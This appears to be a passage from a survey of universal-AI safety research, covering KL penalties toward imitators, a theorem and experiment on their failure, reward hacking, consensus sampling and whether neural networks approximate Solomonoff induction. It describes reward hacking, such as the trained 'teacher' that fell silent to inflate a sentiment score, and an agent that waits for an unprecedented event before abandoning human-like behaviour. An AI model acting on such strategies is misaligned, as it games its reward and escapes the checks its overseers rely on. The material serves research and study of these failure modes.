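Other researchers have studied learners that ask for help but don't use a universal prior. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Golden Handcuffs asks less and less often, but its guarantee is weaker because it rules out only events that are simple enough for the chosen L. The 2025 paper instead assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Under that assumption, its algorithm needs help at a rate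 that approaches zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to environments in which some mistakes are permanent. Its learner can transfer what it knows between similar situations, so it does not have to ask about each one. This relies on a stronger assumption than universal AI makes, that similar situations have similar consequences. The assumption may bring the results closer to practice, because a learner that can rely on similarity does not need to consider every possible program.

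## A warning about keeping trained models close to human behaviour

Golden Handcuffs depends on mentors who can take over when the agent is in doubt. Developers of language models have used a less demanding safeguard, in which they train a model for reward but penalise it for departing from another model that imitates people. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that this penalty may hardly restrain a capable agent if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian one. They then looked for the same weakness in a language model.

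### The penalty

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. The result, called a base model, imitates people in the sense that it continues a text roughly as its writer might have. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn more reward, often from a second network trained to predict people's ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained only to maximise this learned reward may exploit the second network's errors. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a reference model, such as the base model.

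The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to action a. Suppose the base model answers a complaint with an insult once in 1,000 times. A trained model that always insults pays log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. One that insults half the time pays about 4 bits, and one that never does pays almost nothing. If the base model gave insults a probability of zero, even a tiny chance of one would incur an infinite penalty.

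Developers choose how heavily to weight the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the penalty's weight, and rescales the results (Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*). With λ at 0.1, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0. A heavy penalty limits the model to roughly the reference's performance, while a light one lets it exploit mistakes in the reward (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025).

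Cohen and colleagues do not think another measure of distance would do better. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two policies. An agent allowed a distance of 1% from the trusted person could add a 1% chance of doing whatever its flawed reward ranks highest, even if the trusted person would never do it. The KL penalty rules this out if the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation.

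### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In practice the reference is always an imitation, and being close to an imitator does not imply being close to the person. Suppose a person never presses a certain button. An imitator that has observed this person for a while might still assign a 1% probability to pressing it. This is a good imitation, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, but it presses the button 1% of the time, so its divergence from the person is infinite.

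An imitator is most uncertain in situations unlike any in its data. Because the data does not show what the person would do there, a careful Bayesian imitator gives some probability to many courses of action, including some that the person would never take. The universal prior gives the most probability to the simple ones, and maximising reward is one of these because a short program can describe it. An agent that seeks reward can pick whichever of the imitator's possible courses of action brings the most reward.

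The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that an event E has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the best that the agent believes it can attain. Then there is a policy π worth more than v whose total penalty, in bits, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

ξ is the imitator, a universal mixture that has seen the history h, and K is the length of the shortest program for each item. U is the utility function, whose program is very short if it just adds up rewards. The constant d covers the code for planning and for Bayes' rule, and Cohen and colleagues call it small but give no figure. The penalty on the left covers every action until the end of the agent's life, whatever the agent observes.

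The proof modifies every program that the imitator uses to predict the person. Each modified version makes the same predictions as the original until E happens. From then on, it searches for a policy worth more than v and predicts that the person will follow it. This takes Δ extra bits of code, where Δ is the right side of the formula, so the modified version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The training data have left that ratio unchanged because both versions have made identical predictions so far. Together, the modified versions hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which limits the penalty to Δ bits.

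If Δ were 100 bits, an agent could abandon human behaviour for the rest of its life by making ten choices to which the imitator gave a probability of one in a thousand each. Similar programs make the Golden Handcuffs agent wary of new situations, but in an imitator they give the agent an opportunity to abandon human behaviour when a situation is new.

### Waiting for something new

The agent can copy the imitator, without penalty, until a simple event happens for the first time, and then use its whole allowance. There is always another such event to come. For example, the arrival of cycle number 2ⁿ is always unprecedented, and describing it takes little more than the bits needed to write down n. After a million cycles the next power of two is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰, so squaring the amount of experience adds only about one bit to the description. The agent also never has to wait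 for more cycles than have already passed. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. More training data therefore does little to make a given penalty safer.

The claim that the bound is independent of the amount of training goes slightly too far, because the term K(vξ(h)) depends on the history, though it need not be large. An agent that accepts half of the best attainable value can choose v so that vξ(h) is a power of two. For a history of a trillion bits, the term is then around 50 bits, and it grows only with the logarithm of the history's length.

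The theorem's other limits matter more. It shows that a reward-seeking policy with a small penalty exists, but not that any training method would find it. It does not apply when the penalty is strict enough to keep the total below Δ. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad for people, a premise that Cohen and colleagues base partly on the argument that advanced agents would seize control of their reward. Finally, the proof needs an imitator that gives some weight to every short program, including one that imitates people until an arbitrary date and then does something else. A trained network might give such programs no weight. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry people whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. Their answer is a reason to run experiments,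 but it cannot replace them.

### The teacher who stopped talking

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. After each of the student's replies, DistilBERT, a small network that rates sentiment, scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Mixtral base model was also the imitator in the penalty.

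With a fixed penalty per token, the agent either never started to learn or found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed budget for each conversation. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats (about 14 bits) and three with a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

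The agents learned to say nothing rather than to be encouraging, and the student often said nothing back. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and it is so short that many more exchanges fit into 256 tokens. If a warm exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, for example, six of them would earn 5.4, while 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens would earn 16. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for this, and it was silent less consistently.

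Both agents used most of their budget in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so staying silent adds little to the penalty. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length but kept the total budget the same, empty replies remained about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat agent, although the average penalty per token had fallen.

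They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare transcripts. It chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and over the 20-nat agent in 89%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from the base model's. But this is a guess, since they did not count such conversations. Blank forms and broken transcripts on the web may have made empty turns fairly likely under the base model.

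The experiment supports the part of the argument about imitators. Mixtral gave a simple, unhelpful pattern enough probability for reinforcement learning to amplify it with only a small penalty for departing from Mixtral. The experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence happened to be simple and well rewarded. No unprecedented event triggered the change, and the agents were far too weak to seize control. The result is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism on one task with a crude reward.

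### An imitator that withholds probability

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty and changing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described an imitator that acts only where its leading hypotheses about the person agree. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it keeps only the most probable hypotheses. Here, a hypothesis is kept if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

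| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the complaint by email | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Telephone the customer | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the complaint | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | 20% |

As long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses it keeps, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as large as the penalty for departing from the person. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so the penalty for doing it is infinite, which fixes the problem in the button example. Cohen and colleagues summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

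The price is that the imitator may need a lot of help. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes over all time is at most

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, w at one in a thousand and a 1% risk of dropping the truth, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹. It would permit the imitator to ask in every cycle for longer than anyone could wait.

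It did much better in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three steps in eight involve a recommendation, so it asked in roughly 4% of real decisions. But the true hypothesis was on its list from the start, an assumption the three researchers concede is often unrealistic for actual people. They also concede that they have no general method for choosing α, which depends on the unknown w.

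An agent tied to this imitator has the same difficulties, and it must also sometimes refuse to act, because every action may depart further from the imitator than its limit allows. Readers of a LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. One of them argued that reward may extend to new situations better than behaviour does, since a person can judge that malaria has been cured even if the cure involved steps that no person would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this. They expect their approach to allow decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible. A later paper by Ebtekar and Cohen, *Golden Handcuffs*, does not use an imitator.

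Nobody knows how to run the withholding imitator at the scale of a language model. Several separately trained models could represent the leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same possibility might be missing from all of them.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) drew on work on copyright to develop a practical method related to this idea. The method draws an answer from one of several models and tends to reject it if the others give it a much lower probability. Suppose at least two of three models are safe, and an answer has probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.7 under the three models. The method accepts it with a probability of about 0.4%, which is the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three. If the method accepts nothing within R attempts,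 it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models.

In a test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the method never returned a doctored image for any of 30 prompts. It returned nothing for 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. The test was easy because the doctored source gave its own images a probability of 1 and the other sources' images a probability of 0. The main obstacle to using the method with language models is that even harmless models may rarely assign similar probabilities to a long answer, so the method would often return nothing.

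### The penalty in 2026

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model, but this is no longer true. The Chinese model described in *GLM-5* (2026) was trained without the penalty during reinforcement learning for reasoning, because its developers wanted it to improve faster. According to Lambert, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. His own team found that a small penalty made training collapse less severely but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero. He explains that developers increasingly base rewards on whether a program can verify the answer, which is harder to exploit than a network's ratings. These are all open models, and the strongest closed ones may be trained differently.

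The theorem remains relevant when the penalty is dropped. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find the high-reward solutions that diverge little from the original model, even when nothing penalises divergence. A developer who relied on this closeness alone would have poor evidence that a model still behaves much like a person, because the silent teacher was also close to its base model.

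Later work has found other weaknesses in the penalty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that it limits how far a model moves from the reference model but not in which direction, so cheating stays rare only if the reference rarely cheats and the allowance is small. With an allowance of 1 bit, a model can cheat in about 7% of its answers if the reference cheats in one in a million, and in about 58% if the reference cheats in 10%. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made a model cheat less than its base model, but a stronger penalty cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

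*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a danger that does not depend on imitation. If a reward occasionally contains enormous errors, a model can get an enormous average reward by making the wrongly rewarded answers slightly more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.12 bits of KL divergence from the original model. If that answer's reward is wrongly set at a million, the average reward rises by about 10,000 with no real improvement. The reward models tested in the paper did not appear to have such errors, but future sources of reward might.

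The penalty can still be useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference model with the current model led to better true performance than training in a single stage, at a similar measured reward. In theory this should have the same effect as a weaker penalty, so the path a model takes during training seems to matter as well as how far it moves in total. A participant in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. If so, a model could write human-sounding paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should cheat.

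The theorem applies most directly to agents that work for a long time. Developers often set the penalty per token, but a switch to new behaviour adds to the penalty only once. Even an allowance of 0.001 bits per token adds up to 1,000 bits over a task of a million tokens, about 35 times the 20-nat teacher's allowance. Developers who use the penalty to restrain such an agent should therefore limit the total for the whole task. They would still need evidence that the imitator gives dangerous behaviour a low enough probability in situations outside its training data.

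## Whether today's neural networks resemble universal agents

Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for an ideal Bayesian imitator and then had to test a language model separately, because nobody knows how closely a trained network follows the ideal. Every theorem about AIXI leaves a similar gap. A single result can still apply to a real system that shares the relevant feature, but applying the whole theory requires the stronger assumption that capable systems behave increasingly like AIXI as they improve.

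The founders of AIXI Labs hold a version of this premise. They believe that agents which keep learning from reward over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though they admit that the claim needs more rigour and that they are unsure how close the convergence is. A reader of their July 2026 announcement replied that people should distinguish a theoretical claim from a practical one. The reader found it plausible that researchers can define a sequence of long-horizon reinforcement learners that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that AI systems trained by today's popular methods converge to something like AIXI as their capabilities and time horizons grow.

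### Agents designed to approach AIXI

The theoretical claim is nearly a theorem, because a near-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable, meaning that some program produces a sequence of policies that converges to it. Genewein and colleagues add that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. One reason is that the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

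In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI that replaces the two parts no computer can run. It replaces the average over all programs with context tree weighting, which averages over a large family of simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The computation for each new bit grows only in proportion to how far back the models look. It replaces the exhaustive search through possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some futures and concentrates on the actions that have done well in them.

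*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes three of the games on which researchers have tested this agent: a small version of poker with three cards, a search for a goal on a grid of 16 squares, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The last game shows why planning matters. Against a random move, all three choices have an expected score of zero, so an agent that considers only the next round has no reason to prefer any of them. But scissors loses to rock a third of the time, and the agent can then win the next round for certain by playing paper. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this strategy earns 0.25 per round on average.

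According to Kim and Lee, MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally given enough computing time, so it shows that AIXI's basic design can work in a real program. However, its models are a tiny part of the class AIXI considers. A model that looks back 96 bits, the most in Kim and Lee's tests, cannot learn a rule that depends on what happened a thousand bits ago.

### From planning to prediction

AIXI's planner has no obvious counterpart in a language model, which is trained to predict the next token. Two later agents are closer to language models in this respect because they don't need to search through future plans.

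Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed the first of them, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. It judges a possible action by simulating what would happen if it took that action and then behaved as usual. When it finds an action better than its usual one, it takes the better action, and its habits gradually improve. Kim and Lee point out that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They prove a similar result without these assumptions for a version that sometimes acts at random.

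Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also has no model of the environment. It directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, and usually takes the one with the highest prediction.

| Agent | What it learns to predict | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Observations and rewards, given its actions | Searches through possible futures for the best plan |
| Self-AIXI | Observations and rewards, and its own actions | Simulates its usual behaviour after each possible action |
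| AIQI | The total reward that will follow each action | Compares the predictions |

AIQI can calculate the total reward over the next H cycles only after those cycles have passed, so it records the totals at regular intervals long enough for the rewards to have arrived. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best that any policy could still achieve. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, their conditions allow AIQI to look 66 cycles ahead, record a total every 104 cycles and act at random once in a thousand cycles. AIXI has no such guarantee for margins below one quarter, and neither does any other agent that never acts at random.

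The guarantee requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct description of its future rewards, which depend on AIQI's own behaviour. A reflective oracle can meet this requirement, but then AIQI, like AIXI, cannot be run. AIQI also never stops taking random actions, so it will eventually take a fatal one if one is always available.

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting. In eight runs of each of the three games, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW with the same limited computing time, because it spent much less time on each decision. The games are very small, and the comparison favours an agent that does not plan.

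Genewein and colleagues conclude from Self-AIXI and AIQI that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. This answers the simplest objection to comparing language models with universal agents, which is that language models have no explicit planner. But it also makes the comparison less informative, because universal agents can behave differently from one another.

Kim and Lee prove that AIXI and AIQI can learn different things from watching somebody else act. Suppose a task takes several steps and gives a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise, while declining it gives 0.3. A predecessor who attempts the task completes it only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that the average reward for an attempt is 0.15, so it declines. AIXI learns how the task works and plans to complete it for a reward of 1. A finding about AIXI's behaviour may therefore not apply to a system that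 resembles AIQI.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A neural network can learn to predict as a Bayesian would without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose half of the training sequences are all heads, and the other half come from a fair coin. Of 16 sequences, 8 are all heads, and on average one of the other 8 also begins with three heads. Of these 9 sequences, an average of 8.5, or 94%, continue with a fourth head. A network that minimises its average loss must therefore give a fourth head a probability of 94%, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. If the training sequences come from random programs instead of coins, the ideal network performs Solomonoff induction.

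In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained neural networks on the output of random programs. They generated the programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and recorded up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network, in three sizes, on about 64 million sequences each. They also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on sequences for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor.

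On the sequences with a known best predictor, the largest transformer matched that predictor, and so did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. On the output of random programs, larger networks generally predicted better. All of them beat a bound that Grau-Moya and colleagues had calculated from the program behind each sequence, although the networks never saw these programs. Beating this bound does not show that the networks were close to Solomonoff induction, because the bound counts only one program, while Solomonoff induction also benefits from every other program with the same output.

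Some of this learning carried over to other problems. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks. But transformers trained on the algorithmic tasks or on the sequences with a known best predictor did badly when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length. They had learned methods that worked at the training length, which fall well short of a universal method like Solomonoff induction, which has no such limit.

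The experiment supports the theoretical claim for prediction. It is less informative about the practical claim, because developers train language models mainly on human-written text. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025) argue for this view in more detail in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this view and maintains that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", the construction of explicit models such as programs.

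### Whether networks prefer short programs

Good predictions on the training data cannot settle this dispute. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that the No Free Lunch theorems apply even to a network that fits samples from Solomonoff's own distribution. If such a network does well on new inputs, part of the explanation must therefore be a bias in the network or the training method. The usual explanation, that large networks can approximate any function, is not enough, because histograms can too, and nobody expects them to perform complex tasks such as writing software.

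There is some evidence that networks have a suitable bias toward simple functions. The universal prior weights programs by how likely coin tosses are to produce them. Similarly, a network whose internal settings are chosen at random is more likely to compute some functions than others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If we pick settings at random until they fit the training data, we are therefore likely to get one of these simpler functions.

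But the functions that a narrow network can compute are not the same as those with short programs. "Repeat this step a million times" is a short instruction, while a network without loops may need a separate layer for each repetition. Transformers that write out their reasoning before answering can repeat steps, which brings them closer to general-purpose computers. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs, or what it means for practical training methods, which do not pick settings at random.

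They also cite a 2026 paper by Arthur Jacot on ResNets, a common type of deep network. Under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a ResNet's settings is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. So a training method that kept this measure low would favour simple functions, but it is not clear that practical methods do.

### Accurate on average, wrong in rare cases

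Even a network that comes very close to Solomonoff induction may not inherit its guarantees. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose total loss is on average at most η bits higher than that of the ideal. They prove the following bound on its cumulative squared error S in an environment μ:

$$S(\mu,\rho)=O\!\left(K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\right)$$

K(μ) is again the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The first term is the guarantee for Solomonoff induction itself. The second term comes from the approximation and doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Li and Teng also prove that for infinitely many environments the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

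They show how such errors arise by damaging an ideal predictor in a way that barely affects its average loss. Suppose the ideal predictor gives the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones a probability of one in a million. After this beginning, we replace its next 10,000 predictions with ones that give zero and one equal probability. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss in one case out of a million, so the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. But in the environment that produces this sequence, the 10,000 replaced predictions add 5,000 to the predictor's squared error.

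If we instead average over all environments, weighted by the universal prior, the extra error is at most about 0.7η, or 0.007 when η is 0.01 bits. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks but fail badly in rare situations.

This is a serious limitation for safety, because a catastrophe is likely to involve a situation that is rare in the training data. The bound is also useful only if η is small. If a network loses 0.01 bits more per token than the ideal over a text of 100,000 tokens, η is 1,000 bits. The bound then exceeds the largest possible error on the whole text, even for an environment with a prior weight of one in a thousand. Nobody knows the true gap for a frontier model, because the ideal cannot be computed.

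Developers can reduce the problem for dangers they know about by giving the relevant family of tasks a larger share of the training data. Raising that share from one in a million to 1% cuts the factor that multiplies η in the relevant bound from a million to a hundred. This does not help with dangers nobody has thought of, which universal priors are supposed to cover.

### Learners with limited time

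Solomonoff induction considers every program, however slowly it runs. A network must answer after a limited amount of computation, which changes what it can learn.

In cryptography, for example, a secure pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string of bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the generator's code takes 1,000 bits, the key takes 128, and the output is a million bits long. Solomonoff induction would lose at most about 1,128 bits on the whole string, because the programs it considers include the one that produced the string. A fast predictor without the key would lose almost the full million.

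Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a theory of information for learners with limited time. They consider all programs P that can calculate the probabilities of the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

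Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is its average loss on the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining loss is what looks random to such a learner. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity, although a short program produces the whole output.

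A time limit can also make a learner acquire more structure than the ideal needs. In Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited predictor that knows the starting pattern can just apply the rules. A limited one does better if it learns about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders that move across the grid, and how they interact. Similarly, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned only from the rules of its games and from playing against itself. The rules and the training algorithm have short descriptions, so by the standard measure in algorithmic information theory, the trained network contains hardly any information. Yet it plays better than any person because it has stored the results of a great deal of computation.

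A real network therefore depends on shortcuts and stored results that an unlimited predictor would not need, so it is not just a noisier version of Solomonoff induction. This difference affects which of the theory's warnings apply to it. The argument that the universal prior is malign involves programs that simulate entire universes until intelligent life evolves, and no network could run such a simulation to predict a word. The proof about the KL penalty uses programs that search for a rewarding policy. A program that tries every plan is short but impractically slow, and a fast planner may need much more code, which would weaken the bound. Some form of these results might still hold with a time limit, but that would need a proof.

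### Differences in how current systems learn and act

AIXI revises its beliefs after every observation. Most language models stop changing when their training ends, and then learn only from the text they are given. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, handling very long texts and robust planning among the clear practical limitations of current models. UAI offers little help with continual learning because, as Kim and Lee note, the theory assumes a perfect Bayesian learner, for which problems such as forgetting old skills while learning new ones do not arise.

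These limitations don't prevent AI systems from completing large projects. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. In another case, AI translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. Developers give models tools, extra time to reason and software that organises their work, and train them further with reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far these methods supply the planning that AIXI's design requires.

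Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. The practical claim could still be true, since engineers can arrive at a design without knowing the theory behind it. But any convergence would then have to come from the general pressure to make systems more capable, and no one has yet proved that this pressure leads to AIXI rather than to some other kind of competent agent.

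In the discussion of their announcement, one of the founders of AIXI Labs called language models the best known approximation of AIXI. The founders also use the name MC-AIXI-LLM for an agent much like the one Veness and colleagues built, but with a language model in a central role. A reader had suggested that the language model could propose actions and write programs that calculate the reward. Such an agent might be useful for studying safety, but it would be evidence only for the theoretical claim, because its designers would have made it resemble AIXI on purpose.

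### Telling an approximation from an analogy

If networks even roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, their errors should follow a pattern the theory predicts, which could be tested with programs of known length. In a language with seven instructions, such as the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, a random program of 30 instructions has a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁴. Solomonoff induction based on this language would therefore lose at most about 84 bits on the program's output, however long the output is. A network that kept losing 0.1 bits per symbol would exceed that limit, losing 1,000 bits over 10,000 symbols.

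A rough approximation need not reach 84 bits, but its total loss should level off as the sequence gets longer, and the remaining gap should shrink as the network grows. The test would have to leave out programs that take too long to run or whose output looks random to any fast observer. It should also include many programs unlike anything people write. A network that succeeds only on familiar patterns has learned a lot about human data, but it would resemble Solomonoff induction only by analogy. The transformers that failed at four times their training length do not yet pass this test.

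A second test could measure a network's bias by training it on examples that fit two different rules equally well, then checking which rule it follows on new inputs. If one rule's program is 10 bits shorter, the universal prior favours that rule by about 1,000 to 1. Real networks would probably show a weaker preference, but it should grow with the difference in program length. If the preference depended more on how common each rule is in human writing than on program length, the universal prior would be a poor model of the network's bias.

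Both tests concern prediction, so neither would show that a system acts like AIXI. To test that, one could check whether the system experiments when AIXI would. As in the camera example, an experiment gains more reward than it gives up only if enough cycles remain to use the result. How many are enough depends on the odds and rewards. A system that approximates AIXI should experiment only when at least about that many cycles remain, and its threshold should shift when the odds or rewards change. A system that has merely learned that experimenting often helps would follow these shifts less closely.

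Many agents that plan sensibly would pass this test in a familiar game, and language models' training data includes problems of this kind. The experimenters would need to generate the worlds from random programs and let the system discover the odds for itself. They could also let it watch a predecessor that usually fails at a task. If the system attempted the task and succeeded, it would be acting like AIXI. If it declined because such attempts had rarely succeeded, it would be acting like AIQI.

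## Who does this research and who funds it

Only about eight researchers seem to work mainly on universal agents. Most of the others who have published on them since 2025 have written a paper with Marcus Hutter. The field grew out of Hutter's work in Switzerland and Australia. Several of his early students and collaborators now hold senior positions at AI companies, where they have mostly worked on other problems.

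### Hutter's students and collaborators

Hutter, who has a doctorate in physics, joined the Swiss AI institute IDSIA in 2000, the year he defined AIXI. He later became a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He moved to DeepMind in London in 2019 and is still an honorary professor at ANU (*HomePage of Marcus Hutter*). Six people who had worked with him on universal agents also became researchers at DeepMind, and one of them co-founded the company.

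| Researcher | Connection with Hutter | Work on universal agents | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctoral student in Switzerland | Legg–Hutter intelligence | Co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist |
| Jan Leike | Doctoral student at ANU | Dogmatic priors, computability of AIXI, grain of truth | DeepMind; OpenAI, where he co-led the "superalignment" team; Anthropic since 2024 |
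| Tor Lattimore | Doctoral student at ANU | Asymptotically optimal agents | DeepMind |
| Tom Everitt | Doctoral student at ANU | Self-modification, death, reward tampering | DeepMind |
| Joel Veness | Co-author since 2010 | MC-AIXI-CTW | DeepMind |
| Laurent Orseau | Co-author since 2013 | Delusion box, knowledge-seeking agents | DeepMind |

Veness is more closely connected to Hutter than the table shows, since the Chess Programming Wiki lists him and Lattimore as Hutter's academic descendants.

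The group in Canberra was most productive on AI safety around 2015 and 2016. Leike and Hutter published their theorems on bad priors and on AIXI's computability in 2015. According to dblp's *Marcus Hutter*, the first three papers in the proceedings of the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence are by Hutter, Everitt and other co-authors. They are the paper on agents that rewrite their own goals, a proposal for discouraging agents from tampering with their reward, and the paper on death.

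Hutter's students have influenced AI companies much more through other work than through his theory. Legg and Leike wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with four others, including Paul Christiano, who had argued that the universal prior may be malign, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic (ML Anthology, *Legg, Shane*). The six had people choose between two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and used the choices to train the network that rewarded the agent. Developers later used versions of this method, which does not need a universal prior, to turn language models into chatbots.

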